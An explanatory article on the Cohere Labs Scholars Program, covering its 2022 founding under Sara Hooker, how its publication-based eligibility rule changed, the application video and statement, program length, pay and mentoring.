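# The Cohere Labs Scholars Program: founding, design and eligibility rules

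## Why Cohere For AI set up the program in 2022

The Cohere Labs Scholars Program is a paid, full-time apprenticeship in machine learning research. Cohere Labs, the research lab of the Canadian AI company Cohere, runs it for people at the start of a research career, who work remotely with the lab's researchers as mentors. The lab announced the program in September 2022, when it was still called Cohere For AI, and the first cohort began in January 2023. Two more cohorts followed, and Cohere advertised places for a fourth, in 2026. Scholars work on machine learning in general rather than AI safety specifically, though some of their papers concern harmful output from language models.

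The reasoning behind the program came largely from Sara Hooker, the lab's first head, who believed that AI research suffered because it drew on too few people in too few places.

### From for.ai to Cohere Labs

In 2017 a group of friends, classmates and engineers started a remote research collaboration called for.ai to give people early in their careers a way to work with experienced researchers. Cohere Labs describes for.ai as one of the first community-run groups to support independent researchers around the world. Two of its founders, Aidan Gomez and Ivan Zhang, started Cohere with Nick Frosst in 2019. The company builds large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and sells them to businesses.

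Cohere revived the idea five years later and funded it itself. On 14 June 2022, Cohere For AI (2022) announced its launch as a "non-profit research lab and community" for fundamental, open-source work. Hooker came from Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research divisions, to lead it. "This is the lab I wish had existed when I entered the field," Hooker said. The lab took its present name, Cohere Labs, in April 2025.

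The lab's independence from the company is harder to establish. At the launch, VentureBeat reported that the lab would rely on Cohere for resources and funding, but that "a distinct separation" between the two would preserve its independence. TechCrunch's *AI startup Cohere launches a nonprofit research lab* (2022) still predicted scepticism from researchers wary of corporate ties. By then, Cohere had raised $170 million from investors and had a partnership with Google to train models on Google's hardware. Hooker replied that it was up to the lab to prove it would not turn into a business over time. Neither article gives details of the separation, such as whether the lab had its own board or a charter that Cohere could not rewrite.

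The most definite statement about Cohere For AI's legal form comes from a partner, the Edinburgh Futures Institute, whose page *Cohere* describes it as a "registered non-profit" but gives no country or register. Other evidence suggests it was a unit inside the company. An older version of Cohere's leadership page, *We're building the future of language AI*, lists Hooker among the company's leaders as "VP Cohere For AI", and Cohere advertises the lab's research posts as Cohere jobs with Cohere staff benefits.

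Cohere's description of the lab has also changed. Gomez, in a statement to the US Senate, called it Cohere's "non-profit research lab", and Cohere Labs kept that phrase on the program's page after the renaming. Cohere's *Research Scholar*, the advertisement for the 2026 cohort, instead describes the lab as the "dedicated research arm of Cohere", and Cohere (2026) used the same words when it advertised for a research scientist that July. Both descriptions could be true, since a company can run a division that sells nothing and call it non-profit. Neither establishes whether the lab is a separate legal entity or how much Cohere spends on it. Applicants do best to think of it as a company lab that publishes openly.

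### Why newcomers found research hard to enter

Hooker told VentureBeat at the launch that the normal way into research was an undergraduate degree, then a master's, then a PhD. Access to that path depended heavily on where a person lived. People who had not taken it needed another way to show that they could do research, usually a published paper. But a paper on language models requires experiments, which take computing power and usually a colleague who has run some before. People tend to get both by already working in a lab.

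Cohere's own hiring illustrates the pattern, though the examples date from 2026. The listing for the *Research Internship (Winter 2027)* (2026) gives a PhD as the required degree. For a senior scientist post at the lab, Cohere asked for a strong publication record and a PhD or equivalent research experience.

Computing was the other obstacle, though the evidence from 2022 is mixed. TechCrunch cited experts who complained that companies had become fixated on AI projects possible only for people with powerful data centers. It also reported that academic advances and open-source work had made it much easier to build a sophisticated language model than it had been a few years before. Both claims were probably right, because a newcomer could study or adapt a model someone else had released, but training a large new one remained out of reach.

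Companies were also hiring researchers away from universities. Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft hired 52 tenure-track AI professors between 2004 and 2018, according to a count cited by TechCrunch. That is a small loss, fewer than four a year, but each professor would have taught and supervised students.

Hooker's own route into machine learning was indirect. She grew up in several African countries, including Mozambique, Kenya and Liberia, and went to college in Minnesota on a full scholarship. She planned a career in economics, possibly at the World Bank, according to a later Fortune profile. She came across machine learning while working as an analyst in the San Francisco Bay Area, where she joined the online-course company Udemy in 2015. By 2017 she was doing research at Google Brain. She also helped found Delta Analytics, a volunteer group that does data work for non-profits. Hooker entered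 the field without the standard preparation, but she did so after moving to where most of its jobs were. A program that scholars could join from home would remove the need to move.

### The announcement of 22 September 2022

Three months after the lab's launch, Cohere (2022) invited "a class of emerging talent" to work alongside its team. The announcement set an application deadline of 7 November for a cohort that would work from January to August 2023. Datanami published *Cohere For AI Announces ML Scholars Program* (2022) the same day.

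The program's stated aim was to help change "where, how and by whom research is done". The lab said this needed changing because there were very few settings for advanced research on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, and few people had access to large-scale experiments. The program would offer "an alternative point of entry". It required no particular degree or formal research experience, and it excluded anyone who had already published a machine learning paper. A year later, in *Cohere For AI Scholars Program*, Hooker (2023) repeated this message to the mailing list of the Women in Machine Learning network and asked its members to apply.

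Cohere Labs now describes the aim differently. Its program page lists two goals, first producing state-of-the-art research on frontier AI and then giving people at the beginning of their careers a way into a top industry lab. These goals are easy to combine if Hooker was right that wider access makes for better research. Otherwise, a lab that selects for one will sometimes have to give up some of the other.

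### Hooker's argument and Kahn's doubt

Hooker made her case to Jeremy Kahn, Fortune's AI editor, in the week after the announcement. Kahn wrote *Expanding access to cutting edge A.I.* for businesses that could not find enough skilled staff, while Hooker was concerned with the research itself.

Hooker first argued that access is unequal. Practical experience of building the most advanced systems goes mainly to people from PhD programs at a few major universities, and whole regions miss out. She had helped to set up Google's AI lab in Ghana, and she named Africa as one of many places that the field was leaving behind. Kahn's article gives no figures on this, but the claim is easy to believe given the barriers to entry. By her account, her opponents also accept that access is unequal, but they assume that widening it means sacrificing progress.

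Hooker also told Kahn that large technology companies have filled their research departments with people who used to work in academic labs. These people all do research in the same way, she said, and groupthink sets in. The rule against published authors fits this argument because the lab wanted "new spaces that exist outside that system". In the later Fortune profile, she said that Silicon Valley can breed mediocre ideas because so many people there attend the same dinner parties and listen to the same tastemakers.

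This is the weaker part of the case. Hooker had worked at Google Brain, so her view carries some weight, but it is one person's impression, and big labs have produced ideas that changed the field. A group of Google researchers that included Gomez developed the transformer, the design behind most large language models.

It is also unclear how independent the program could be of the established research system. Hooker, Gomez and Frosst had all worked at Google Brain. Kahn reported that the lab would choose scholars for the strength of their ideas and the projects they wanted to pursue. But according to both the announcement and the lab's later guidance, mentors propose the projects and the lab matches scholars to them. Newcomers may well bring a fresh perspective under that arrangement, but they work on questions that established researchers have already chosen.

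Hooker concluded that more diverse teams are more likely to innovate. Of the idea that wider entry slows progress, she said, "It is completely the opposite." Kahn's article cites no study in support. The best evidence came later, from the lab's Aya project, which brought together more than 3,000 researchers from 119 countries and led to an openly released model that covers 101 languages, over 50 of them previously underserved. Hooker told Fortune that the lab had picked a neglected problem and that everyone else was now scrambling to catch up. Aya is a fair example of people from elsewhere working on something the big labs had passed over, but it came out of the lab's open community, and the Scholars Program is much more selective.

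Cohere Labs counts 14 published papers from the program's first three cohorts, whose scholars represented 18 countries. Five of the eight papers it displays deal with several languages at once, which suggests that scholars worked on different problems from those at a typical English-centered lab. These figures don't account for the time given by the more than 25 people who have served as project mentors, and nobody knows what they would have published if they had spent it on their own work. The lab also set out to find "rising stars", so good results may reflect careful selection as much as the variety of the people selected.

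Kahn agreed with Hooker about diversity and urged companies to train people from other backgrounds. He described Cohere For AI as a research "collective" whose members choose their own problems, provided they open-source the systems they build. Some members were interested in symbolic AI, which works by explicit logical rules and has little in common with Cohere's products. Kahn was not sure this approach would last, because he had seen OpenAI start in much the same spirit. OpenAI also began as a non-profit, and in 2016 it held a free, self-organizing "unconference" in San Francisco that was supposed to welcome a wider range of people and ideas than an academic meeting, but it did not hold another. By 2022 it was a for-profit company with a cap on investors' returns, closely tied to Microsoft and focused mainly on very large models.

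The comparison applies more to the lab than to the Scholars Program, since an apprenticeship with fixed dates, pay and assigned mentors can work without a self-governing collective. Cohere For AI also could not have followed OpenAI's path exactly, because it depended from the start on a company with models to sell. The more likely risk was that Cohere would lose interest or steer the research toward its products. The record on this so far is mixed. The lab has kept releasing papers and models, and the program reached a fourth round of recruitment, but the lab now reports to the executive who directs Cohere's AI research.

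### The lab since Hooker left

That executive is Joelle Pineau, who previously led Meta's Fundamental AI Research labs. Hemmadi (2025) reported in the Canadian business outlet The Logic on 14 August 2025 that Cohere had recruited her to the new post of chief AI officer. Hooker had announced her departure that summer. BetaKit's *Marzieh Fadaee promoted to head of Cohere Labs* reports that Hooker said she would stay through September to oversee applications to the Scholars Program, and that Cohere confirmed Pineau would oversee the lab.

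Marzieh Fadaee, until then a staff research scientist at the lab, took over as head. Fadaee (2025) announced the appointment on 5 September, while Hooker was still at the company. Hemmadi's *Former Cohere executives launch startup Adaption Labs* (2025) reports that Hooker left later that month and started Adaption Labs with Sudip Roy, another former Cohere executive. Fadaee had worked under Hooker since early 2023, so the program passed to someone who had been at the lab for nearly all of its existence. HumanX's *Joelle Pineau*, a speaker biography for a September 2026 conference, still described Pineau as overseeing the lab.

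Earlier in 2026, the research menu on Cohere's website listed Research Scholars. By 4 December, Cohere had removed that entry but kept those for the lab's open science community and its grants. The change is weak evidence that the program has ended, but it is a reason to check that a round is open before applying.

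## Who may apply, and how the rule changed

In every round whose terms are known, people could apply to the Scholars Program without a degree or research experience. When Cohere For AI announced the program in 2022, it excluded people who had already published. By 2024 it was accepting them, though the lab still prefers applicants with few or no papers.

### The 2022 rule

In the announcement Datanami published, the lab required neither "specific degrees" nor "formal experience working in a research setting". Its "one criterion for selection" was that an applicant "cannot have published a machine learning paper previously". Kahn reported the same rule a few days later, but wrote "academic research paper" instead of "machine learning paper".

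Neither the lab nor Kahn explained what counted as published. Many machine learning researchers post preprints, which are papers put online before peer review. Others write workshop papers, which are usually short and get a lighter review for a small meeting attached to a big conference. Someone whose only work was a preprint, or who was sixth of ten authors on a paper, could not tell from the announcement whether to apply.

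In the job listing for the same cohort, however, Cohere invited applications "regardless of previous academic experience or publication record". It listed having no published research as only one of three signs that a person might be a good fit, and encouraged people to apply even if they did not match all three. A person with one paper might therefore have applied after reading the listing but not after reading the announcement. The announcement was firmer and is consistent with Kahn's report, so the lab probably did require applicants to have no published research. It is unknown whether the lab ever rejected anyone for having published.

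The rule made some practical sense. Looking up an applicant's papers takes a minute, while judging how much help that person has had in life is almost impossible. By excluding people who had already published, the rule also protected places for beginners. A selector choosing between someone with three good papers and someone with none will find it hard to pick the second, even if they support newcomers in principle.

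But publication is only a rough guide to who belongs to the research system that Hooker wanted to look beyond. An undergraduate who had spent a year in a famous professor's group without finishing a paper could apply, while a self-taught programmer who had helped volunteers write one workshop paper could not, if workshop papers counted. A rejected applicant who then published would also have lost the right to apply again. Cohere Labs now welcomes repeat applications and treats them as a sign of commitment.

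### The reversal

The lab had dropped the exclusion by August 2024, when it was recruiting its 2025 cohort. Cohere wrote in that year's listing, "We will accept scholars who have previously published," and repeated the sentence a year later in the listing for the 2026 cohort.

No wording on publications has been found for the 2024 cohort. Hooker mentioned neither papers nor degrees in her September 2023 message to the Women in Machine Learning network. Brittawnya Prince had described the round in a post on Cohere's blog, dated 31 July 2023. According to a summary on Plushcap, a site that digests company blogs, applicants needed no research degree or experience. The summary does not mention papers. The lab could therefore have dropped the rule in either 2023 or 2024.

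In the sentence announcing the change, Cohere explained that the lab wanted to "provide opportunities for aspiring researchers who face great obstacles" in entering machine learning. This is an odd reason for admitting people who have published, and would have been a better reason for continuing to exclude them, because they have already overcome one of the main obstacles.

The sentence makes more sense if most of the obstacles remain after a first paper, which is plausible. A student at a university with little computing power can publish a small study and still have no way to run large experiments, and no one nearby who has run them. The lab may have come to think that the 2022 rule was turning away some of the people the program existed to help, but this is an inference, since Cohere did not state the connection.

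The lab may have had other motives too, though these are guesses. It launched its Aya model in February 2024, and under the old rule any volunteer who became an author on an Aya paper would have been barred from the Scholars Program six months later. The lab also hopes for a publication from each project, so it may have preferred applicants who had already written one.

Cohere Labs still says on the program page that it is "particularly interested" in people with strong engineering skills and creative thinking but "limited experience or no experience with published papers". Cohere's *Charting new paths into ML research*, apparently a draft redesign of the page, repeats this and also describes the people the lab is looking for as "early-career researchers". Published applicants are now eligible, but a long list of papers may be a disadvantage, and the lab does not disclose how much weight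 it gives this preference. The current policy is fairer to people with one minor paper but harder to interpret, since an applicant with four papers can no longer tell in advance whether applying is a waste of time.

The program still asks for much less academic background than Cohere's research internships do. In late 2023, Cohere required its research interns to be studying for a PhD in machine learning, natural language processing or a related subject. For fall 2026, it was still looking for PhD students but would also consider "exceptional non-PhD candidates". A beginner with no degree could reasonably apply to the Scholars Program but would need to be very unusual to get an internship.

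### Engineering skill, visas and regions

Cohere wants "a strong engineering background" in place of academic credentials. The phrase appears in the listings for the 2023, 2025 and 2026 cohorts, and each time Cohere accepts regular contributions to open-source projects, past work experience or a portfolio as evidence. The listings describe this background as a sign of a good fit rather than a strict requirement, but applicants should take it seriously because research on language models involves a great deal of programming. In *Research 101*, a scholar from the first cohort recalls being told by someone at the lab to "Just start coding!" after spending too long searching the literature for a perfect method.

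This requirement also favors some people over others, because open-source work takes free time and work experience takes an employer willing to hire. Both kinds of experience are still easier to get than a place on a PhD program, particularly for someone who is already a software engineer. When Cohere stopped listing a lack of publications as a good sign, it began listing enthusiasm for open-ended problems and the "grit" to keep going through failed attempts. These are reasonable qualities to want in a researcher, but much harder to check than a publication record.

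In the listings for the 2025 and 2026 cohorts, Cohere said that scholars did not have to move and that it would not sponsor visas or provide relocation support. The 2022 listing had no terms on visas or relocation. On the program page, the lab answers a question about work permits only by saying that the program is remote-first, so applicants should rely on the clearer terms in the listings.

The lab will not help applicants get a different visa. This hardly matters to people living in their own country, but it could matter a great deal to a foreign student whose visa restricts paid work. Students in that position may want to check whether they can legally take a full-time job before they apply.

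In 2022, Kahn described the program as open to people from "almost any region of the world". Cohere was more specific in its listing for the 2026 cohort, giving the locations as Canada, the United States, the United Kingdom, Europe, Latin America, Africa, the Middle East and Asia-Pacific. These regions contain most of the world's population, but the listing does not break them down by country.

An earlier copy of the listing, from when Cohere first posted it in August 2025, listed only Canada, the United States and the United Kingdom as locations. Cohere probably widened the list afterwards, because it also rewrote the description of that year's projects between the two versions, but the job board carrying the earlier copy may have cut the list short. Either way, an engineer in Kenya who saw that copy would have had good reason to think the program was closed to them, which is a bad result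 for a program meant to reach people outside the usual places.

### Three invented applicants

A self-taught engineer in Nairobi might have three years of experience as a software developer and contribute to an open-source library, but have no degree or papers. This person would have been eligible in 2022 and matched what both the announcement and the listing asked for. Under the 2025 rules, the engineer is still eligible and still the kind of applicant the lab prefers. The later version of the listing includes Africa among its regions, and working from home removes the need for a visa. But the rule change brings this applicant no benefit and adds competition from people who can point to finished research.

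The second applicant is a master's student in São Paulo with one workshop paper. In 2022, the student's eligibility depended on whether that paper counted as a publication, and the lab never defined the term. Some researchers would not count it, because many workshops do not publish formal proceedings and authors often submit the same work to a conference later. If it did count, the announcement ruled the student out. The listing still invited an application, so it would have been sensible to ask the lab. In 2025, the student was clearly eligible, and one workshop paper fits easily with "limited experience". Applicants like this gained the most from the change, provided their studies left them free to work full-time.

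The 2022 announcement excluded a PhD student in London with four conference papers, for example, on any reasonable definition of "published". The student's only hope was the listing's general encouragement to apply. In 2025 the same student could apply, but would fall outside the group in which the lab is particularly interested. A strong engineering record might make up for that. So might a real obstacle, such as a department that cannot pay for large experiments, judging by the reason Cohere gave for admitting published applicants. A student who already works with a well-equipped lab would have a weak claim to a place, and could apply for a Cohere internship instead.

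### Who the lab admitted

Public biographies give some idea of whom the program has reached, but only three of the 21 scholars Cohere Labs counts have biographies detailed enough to check.

The scholar who wrote *Research 101* fits the 2022 rule well. This scholar's first publication was the data-pruning paper written during the program, on removing less useful text from a language model's training data. In the post, the scholar mentions college but no particular degree. The scholar also mentions a performance review at KUNGFU.AI, an AI consultancy in Austin, and so had apparently worked in the industry already. The scholar describes the eight months as "like an accelerated first year of a PhD", though without the academic surroundings and with less uncertainty about what to study.

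Luiza Pozzobon, a co-author of that paper, was also new to publishing but had more academic experience. The bibliographic profile *Luiza Pozzobon* lists at least four papers, all from 2023 or 2024, though such profiles can miss minor work. The Org, a site that collects staff biographies, lists an undergraduate research fellowship in deep learning in 2019, followed by jobs as a data scientist and machine learning engineer. Pozzobon began a master's degree in computer engineering at Unicamp, a Brazilian university, in 2022 and is now a PhD student at the University of Washington.

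The third scholar joined in January 2024. In 2023, this scholar had a paper accepted at a workshop of ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences, and started a research internship. This record is the best available clue to the missing rule for the 2024 cohort. Either the lab had dropped the exclusion by then or it did not count workshop papers. In both cases, the master's student in São Paulo would have had a chance a year before the lab is known to have changed its listing.

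These three scholars suggest that the program partly met its aim. The two from the first cohort had no known earlier papers, and Pozzobon came from a Brazilian university rather than one of the few institutions that Hooker thought supplied too much of the field. But both had been to university and had apparently worked in machine learning, and the third already had research experience. None of them clearly lacked an academic background, though the rules were also meant to admit people who did. Such people may well be among the other 18, but they would be harder to find, since scholars who stay in research have more reason to list their degrees and papers publicly.

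## How to apply, and how scholars are chosen

Cohere has recruited scholars once a year, with a deadline between late August and early November for a start the following January. In the most recent known round, in August 2025, applicants sent a personal statement and a short video about one of Cohere's papers. No round for a 2027 cohort appears to have opened.

### Deadlines from 2022 to 2025

| Cohort | Deadline | Start | Wait |
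|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 7 November 2022 | January 2023 | about two months |
| 2024 | 11 September 2023 | January 2024 | about four months |
| 2025 | 30 August 2024 | 6 January 2025 | just over four months |
| 2026 | 29 August 2025 | 12 January 2026 | four and a half months |

The wait between the application deadline and the start of the program more than doubled over the four rounds. Cohere has not explained why. An earlier deadline gives the lab time for several stages of selection and lets successful applicants give notice at work, which matters for a full-time program that looks for people with engineering experience.

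But applicants now have less time to prepare. In 2022, the deadline came 46 days after Datanami published the announcement. Cohere Labs says applications now open in August, and the last two deadlines fell at the end of that month, so applicants had about four weeks at most. Some people heard late, because Hooker posted the 2023 call to the Women in Machine Learning list on 4 September, a week before applications closed.

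The published deadlines for 2025 also differed by an hour. Cohere set its deadline at 11 p.m. Mountain Standard Time on 29 August and warned that it would not consider late applications. The job board carrying the listing gave an earlier time, 1 a.m. Eastern Daylight Time on 30 August (8 a.m. in Nairobi). Cohere probably meant daylight time, which most of the Mountain zone uses in August, but the earlier deadline was the safe one to follow.

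### What applicants did in the 2025 round

Applicants started with the job listing, which linked to the program page and to a guide on preparing their materials. They could also register for a live information session on 15 August, two weeks before the deadline. Cohere promised to add a recording to the listing afterwards.

According to Cohere's *Scholars Info Session!!* (2024), the session a year earlier was an hour online with Hooker and some of the current scholars, and people could ask questions. It started at 11 a.m. Eastern time, which was 1 a.m. in Sydney, so a recording matters for a program that recruits worldwide. These sessions are probably most useful to people outside universities, who may not know anyone who has applied for a research job.

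The listing does not specify what applicants had to submit. The best account comes from Andreas Stöffelbauer, a data scientist who applied that month and later put his application online. *Cohere Labs Scholars Program 2026* (Stöffelbauer, 2025) describes two parts: a five-minute video discussing possible extensions to one of Cohere's recent research papers, and a personal statement of under 500 words. It does not mention a CV, but the lab may well have asked for one, since it wanted evidence of engineering skill and the video and statement provide little. It is unclear whether earlier rounds used the same format.

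Applicants do not have to propose a research project. Cohere Labs says it wants them to concentrate on showing their skills, and it matches scholars to projects later. This helps beginners, because a good proposal depends on knowing what other people have tried and how much computing an experiment would need. Applicants still do some of the same thinking for the video, since an extension to a paper is a small research idea. But they can start from a finished paper, with its methods and results laid out, and do not have to plan eight months of work.

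### What the video and the statement can show

The video is a sensible test for people with no publications, because an applicant can read a paper and talk about it without computing power or a supervisor. To suggest a good extension, the applicant has to understand the paper's findings, notice a question that remains open and think of an experiment that could help settle it. Scholars need much the same skills, because they work on projects that mentors have proposed.

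Suppose an applicant chose *One Tokenizer To Rule Them All*, one of the scholar papers that Cohere Labs displays. A tokenizer is the software that splits text into the pieces a language model reads. *One Tokenizer To Rule Them All* found that training the tokenizer on more languages than the model mainly learns from makes it easier to add new languages later. A good video might pick a language whose script the tokenizer had never covered, predict that most of the benefit would disappear, and describe the comparison needed to check. Even a wrong prediction would show how the applicant thinks, while proposing to "try more languages" would show little more than that they had read the summary.

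Kahn reported in 2022 that the lab would choose scholars for the strength of their ideas. The video is the part of the application best suited to judging that, but it is a poor way to judge whether someone can carry out an idea. Proposing an experiment takes much less programming than running one, and a five-minute video is almost no evidence of whether an applicant will keep going after a month of failed runs.

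A video also favors people who are comfortable presenting, probably in English, so a shy applicant with better ideas could lose out. That is a drawback for a lab that wants people from places the field has overlooked. Cohere offered a form for requesting accommodations during recruitment, which might help someone with a disability that makes speaking on camera difficult, but it's unclear whether it would help someone whose English is hesitant.

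Applicants can also get help with the ideas. A colleague in the field or a chatbot could suggest an extension. The lab would need a live conversation to find out how much the applicant understands, because a reviewer watching a recording cannot ask follow-up questions.

The personal statement covers topics such as why the applicant wants to do research and what has stood in the way. It may be an applicant's best chance to explain, for example, that their university has no computing cluster. But reviewers cannot easily check what people write about themselves, and 500 words leave little room for technical detail. People who have had help with applications before will also tend to write better statements.

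### Andreas Stöffelbauer's application

Stöffelbauer had worked at Microsoft and was apparently at the travel company Skyscanner when applying. The statement, dated 29 August 2025, the deadline, also mentions teaching machine learning part-time at LSE and blog posts with hundreds of thousands of readers, but no published research papers.

It opens with Stöffelbauer's claim to have "always been a researcher at heart" and supports this mostly with examples of spotting useful ideas early. At Microsoft, Stöffelbauer was already finding relevant examples and adding them to a language model's prompt when OpenAI's text-davinci was still the leading model. Stöffelbauer also presented the LoRA paper, on a way to adapt large models with less compute, to colleagues within days of its publication.

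In the middle of the statement, Stöffelbauer described an independent project called CCLIP. It builds on CLIP, a method for training a model to match images with their captions. Stöffelbauer wanted the model to learn more from concepts that different images share, and planned to hide parts of the captions and include wrong captions that are hard to tell from the right ones. Stöffelbauer connected the project to Cohere's interest in efficient training and suggested that a successful version could support future Cohere models, including Aya Vision. Stöffelbauer then wrote that the project was difficult to do alone and that the program would provide mentorship and a research environment.

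The engineering credentials come next, including work on search ranking at Skyscanner and on AI tools at Microsoft. Stöffelbauer wanted to learn how to train models across many machines and hoped to become a research engineer after the program.

Stöffelbauer was a reasonable match for the listing, having relevant work experience, being able to explain technical subjects and having started a research project unprompted. The lab still turned the application down in what Stöffelbauer calls the "initial round".

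Stöffelbauer gives no reason for the rejection, but the statement has some weaknesses. In it, Stöffelbauer writes that CCLIP could bring "a quantum leap in training efficiency" without reporting even a small experiment, so a researcher would probably discount the claim. The statement also covers past successes at far greater length than what Stöffelbauer could not do without the program. The lab may have preferred someone with fewer opportunities than a data scientist who had worked at Microsoft, although at least two scholars in the first cohort had apparently worked in the industry too.

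The problem may also have been something other than the statement, such as a weaker video or better applicants. The lab might reject a good applicant who suits none of that year's projects.

This case shows that the 2025 selection had more than one round, and that solid industry experience and the applicant's own research idea were not enough to pass the first. It cannot show what would have been enough. Successful applicants have had less reason to post their rejected drafts or explain their choices, but a successful application would help future applicants more than speculation about this one.

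### Later stages and the odds

What happens after the first round is not public. Stöffelbauer posted the application on 23 September 2025, so the lab had made at least some of its first decisions within 25 days of the deadline. The cohort was due to start more than fifteen weeks later, which left plenty of time for interviews or a coding test. Either would test something the video doesn't, but there is no known account from an applicant who got past the first round.

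Cohere also has not published the number of applicants or an acceptance rate, so the program's selectivity is not publicly known. Cohere Labs counts 21 scholars over three cohorts, an average of seven a year. That is a small number for a program open to most of the world, so a rejection is not strong evidence that an applicant was weak.

Rejected applicants may reapply, and the lab counts a repeat application in their favor. It is unclear whether they get feedback, and it would be hard to know what to change without it. The first attempt should still make the second easier, since applicants will have practiced reading a paper critically and can spend the year building something that shows engineering skill.

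Cohere might use AI tools to help select future scholars. In its listing for a winter 2027 research internship, Cohere says that it may use such tools to screen applicants, but that they do not limit which applications its recruiters may review. The scholar listings for 2024 and 2025 did not include this notice.

### No sign of a 2027 round

Applications for a 2027 cohort should have opened in August 2026, based on the program's usual schedule. The Cohere Labs program page still listed an August opening in June 2026, but there is no known listing or announcement for the new cohort. Cohere later removed Research Scholars from its website's research menu. The latest deadline in any earlier round was 7 November, so even if Cohere ran a round without announcing it, that round has almost certainly closed.

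The research internship that Cohere advertised on 26 August is separate from the Scholars Program. It lasts four to six months and is mainly for PhD students, and some of its research feeds into Cohere's products. Cohere was already hiring research interns in 2023, when the Scholars Program was also recruiting, so the new listing is not evidence that internships have replaced the program. The lab was still growing that summer, since Cohere advertised a research scientist post there in July.

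The missing round would have been the first to open since Hooker left, and the program may have lost its main supporter inside the company. Alternatively, the lab may be skipping a year or moving the program to a different time of year. Cohere has not announced that the program has ended, and there is too little evidence to choose between these explanations.

Prospective applicants can watch Cohere's careers page for openings. Cohere says it posts genuine openings only there and on LinkedIn, and advises people to check any listing they find elsewhere. To prepare, applicants could pick a recent paper from the lab and try to explain in five minutes what research they would do next.

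## What scholars do: length, pay, projects and mentors

Each scholar works full-time on a machine learning project that the lab assigns, usually from home and for eight months. Cohere pays scholars a salary but has not made the amount public. Projects can be large; one scholar led experiments that trained language models on 128 high-end chips at a time.

### Length by cohort

| Cohort | Start | End | Length |
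|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | January 2023 | August 2023 | eight months |
| 2024 | January 2024 | August 2024 | eight months |
| 2025 | 6 January 2025 | 11 July or 29 August 2025 | six or eight months |
| 2026 | 12 January 2026 | 29 August 2026 | eight months |

The 2023 dates come from the announcement, the 2024 dates from Hooker's message to the Women in Machine Learning list, and the 2026 dates from Cohere's listing.

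The length of the 2025 program is unclear. In a listing on two job boards, Cohere described an eight-month program ending on 29 August, but in a nearly identical listing on a third, it described a six-month program ending on 11 July.

July is the more likely end month. Cohere's page for the August 2024 information session gave the program's dates as January to July, and so did a blog post from the same month, according to Plushcap's summary. The shorter listing also describes "an 6-month" program, which looks like a hasty edit of "an 8-month". But Cohere could have extended the program afterwards. It may have adapted the eight-month version from 2025 for the following year, since the 2026 end date, 29 August, is a Saturday but was a Friday in 2025. Start and end dates from a 2025 scholar would show which length is right, but none are known.

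If the program did end on 11 July, scholars had 27 working weeks instead of 34, and the lost weeks were those when researchers are usually running their last experiments and writing up. Max Marion, the first-cohort scholar who wrote *Research 101*, posted the data-pruning paper *When Less is More* with five co-authors on 8 September 2023, just after the eight-month program ended. If that program had ended in July, the last two months of work on the paper would have been unpaid.

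Six months can still be enough to produce a draft paper. Abagyan, Salamanca and colleagues (2025) posted *One Tokenizer To Rule Them All* on 12 June 2025. Khairi, D'souza and colleagues (2025) posted *When Life Gives You Samples*, about getting better answers from a model by generating several and choosing among them, on 25 June. The lab displays both as scholar papers. If their lead authors started that January, each had a public draft within 25 weeks.

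Cohere Labs says scholars "work towards publication within the program period", which is realistic for a preprint but rarely for a conference paper. Two of Pozzobon's papers appeared at a conference in December 2023, more than three months after the first cohort finished. Scholars are likely to have to answer reviewers' comments after their pay has stopped, whichever program length applies.

### Pay, remote work and the full-time rule

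In its draft redesign of the program page, Cohere promises an "industry competitive salary". No figure is public for any cohort, and the phrase is too vague for applicants to budget from. Machine learning engineers earn far more in San Francisco than in Nairobi, and Cohere does not say which market it means or whether pay depends on where a scholar lives. An applicant with rent or dependants to cover has good reason to ask about the amount before accepting.

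One job feed's copy of the 2026 listing includes six weeks of paid leave as a Cohere benefit. This is probably the yearly allowance for Cohere's staff, which would come to about four weeks over an eight-month contract.

Scholars can work at a Cohere office if they live near one or are visiting, but they do not have to. Since they also earn a salary, they avoid two common barriers to getting research experience: moving to an expensive city and working for months without pay. This matters most to people with little money or with family they cannot leave. Remote work has drawbacks, such as mentors in distant time zones and fewer chances to overhear how other people solve a problem, but most people who could not have moved would accept them.

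Cohere Labs requires scholars to work full-time, explaining that they need to keep up with the pace of machine learning research. That is a fair reason, because a project that takes twice as long is more likely to be overtaken by somebody else's paper. But the rule excludes parents who can only work during school hours, students who cannot pause their courses and anyone who needs to keep an existing job.

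The rule can mean giving up a job, as Marion's case shows. Marion's April 2023 résumé lists four years as an engineer at KUNGFU.AI, ending in January 2023, the month the program began (Marion, 2023). A salary makes such a move affordable for eight months but gives no security afterwards. Cohere's draft page shows the logos of places scholars have gone next, including Nvidia, Stanford AI and Cohere, but it doesn't show how many went to each or how many found nothing suitable.

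University students can join the program. Pozzobon did so partway through a master's degree, though it is unclear whether the degree was on hold at the time. The terms probably let in more people than they keep out, since an unpaid or office-based program would have excluded many of the same carers and workers, as well as everyone who could not afford to take part. A few part-time places would still help, especially on projects that are unlikely to be overtaken by other research.

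### How the lab matches scholars to projects

Kahn reported that the lab would judge candidates partly on the projects they wanted to pursue. This seems to conflict with the announcement Datanami published, in which mentors propose the projects. The announcement is the better guide, because the lab has described the process in much the same way ever since. It now says it considers each successful applicant's skills, interests and background alongside its own research projects. Hooker may have meant only that the lab would ask candidates what kind of work appealed to them. Even if the lab had admitted Stöffelbauer, the CCLIP project would probably have had to wait.

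This arrangement spares beginners from writing a proposal and gives them a mentor who presumably wants to see the result. The drawback is that they get less practice at choosing problems, which researchers later have to do for themselves.

Scholars have some say in the research once they start. Marion's duties included "research direction" as well as setting up experiments, training models and finding slow parts of the data-processing software. Cohere also promises on its draft page that scholars will lead their matched project. It is not known whether they can turn down a match or switch projects if the first one fails.

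### Mentors and computing

The lab counts more than 25 project mentors for its 21 scholars, and the scholars whose mentors are known had two or three each. John Dang, a scholar in 2024, names Ahmet Üstün and Hooker as advisers. Pozzobon worked with Hooker, Beyza Ermis and Patrick Lewis. The tokenizer paper marks Üstün and Hooker as the principal senior advisers.

Hooker, who was also running the lab, appears in all three cases. These accounts may be a poor guide to mentoring after September 2025, when Hooker left. There is no public information on how often scholars and mentors meet. On its draft page, Cohere describes them as working "in lock-step", which could mean a daily conversation or a weekly call, and that difference matters a lot to someone working alone at home.

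Computing is better documented. The lab promises scholars access to a "large-scale experimental framework", and their projects support this claim. Marion's résumé describes work with models of more than a billion parameters (the numbers a model learns) and with more than a trillion tokens (the pieces of text it learns from).

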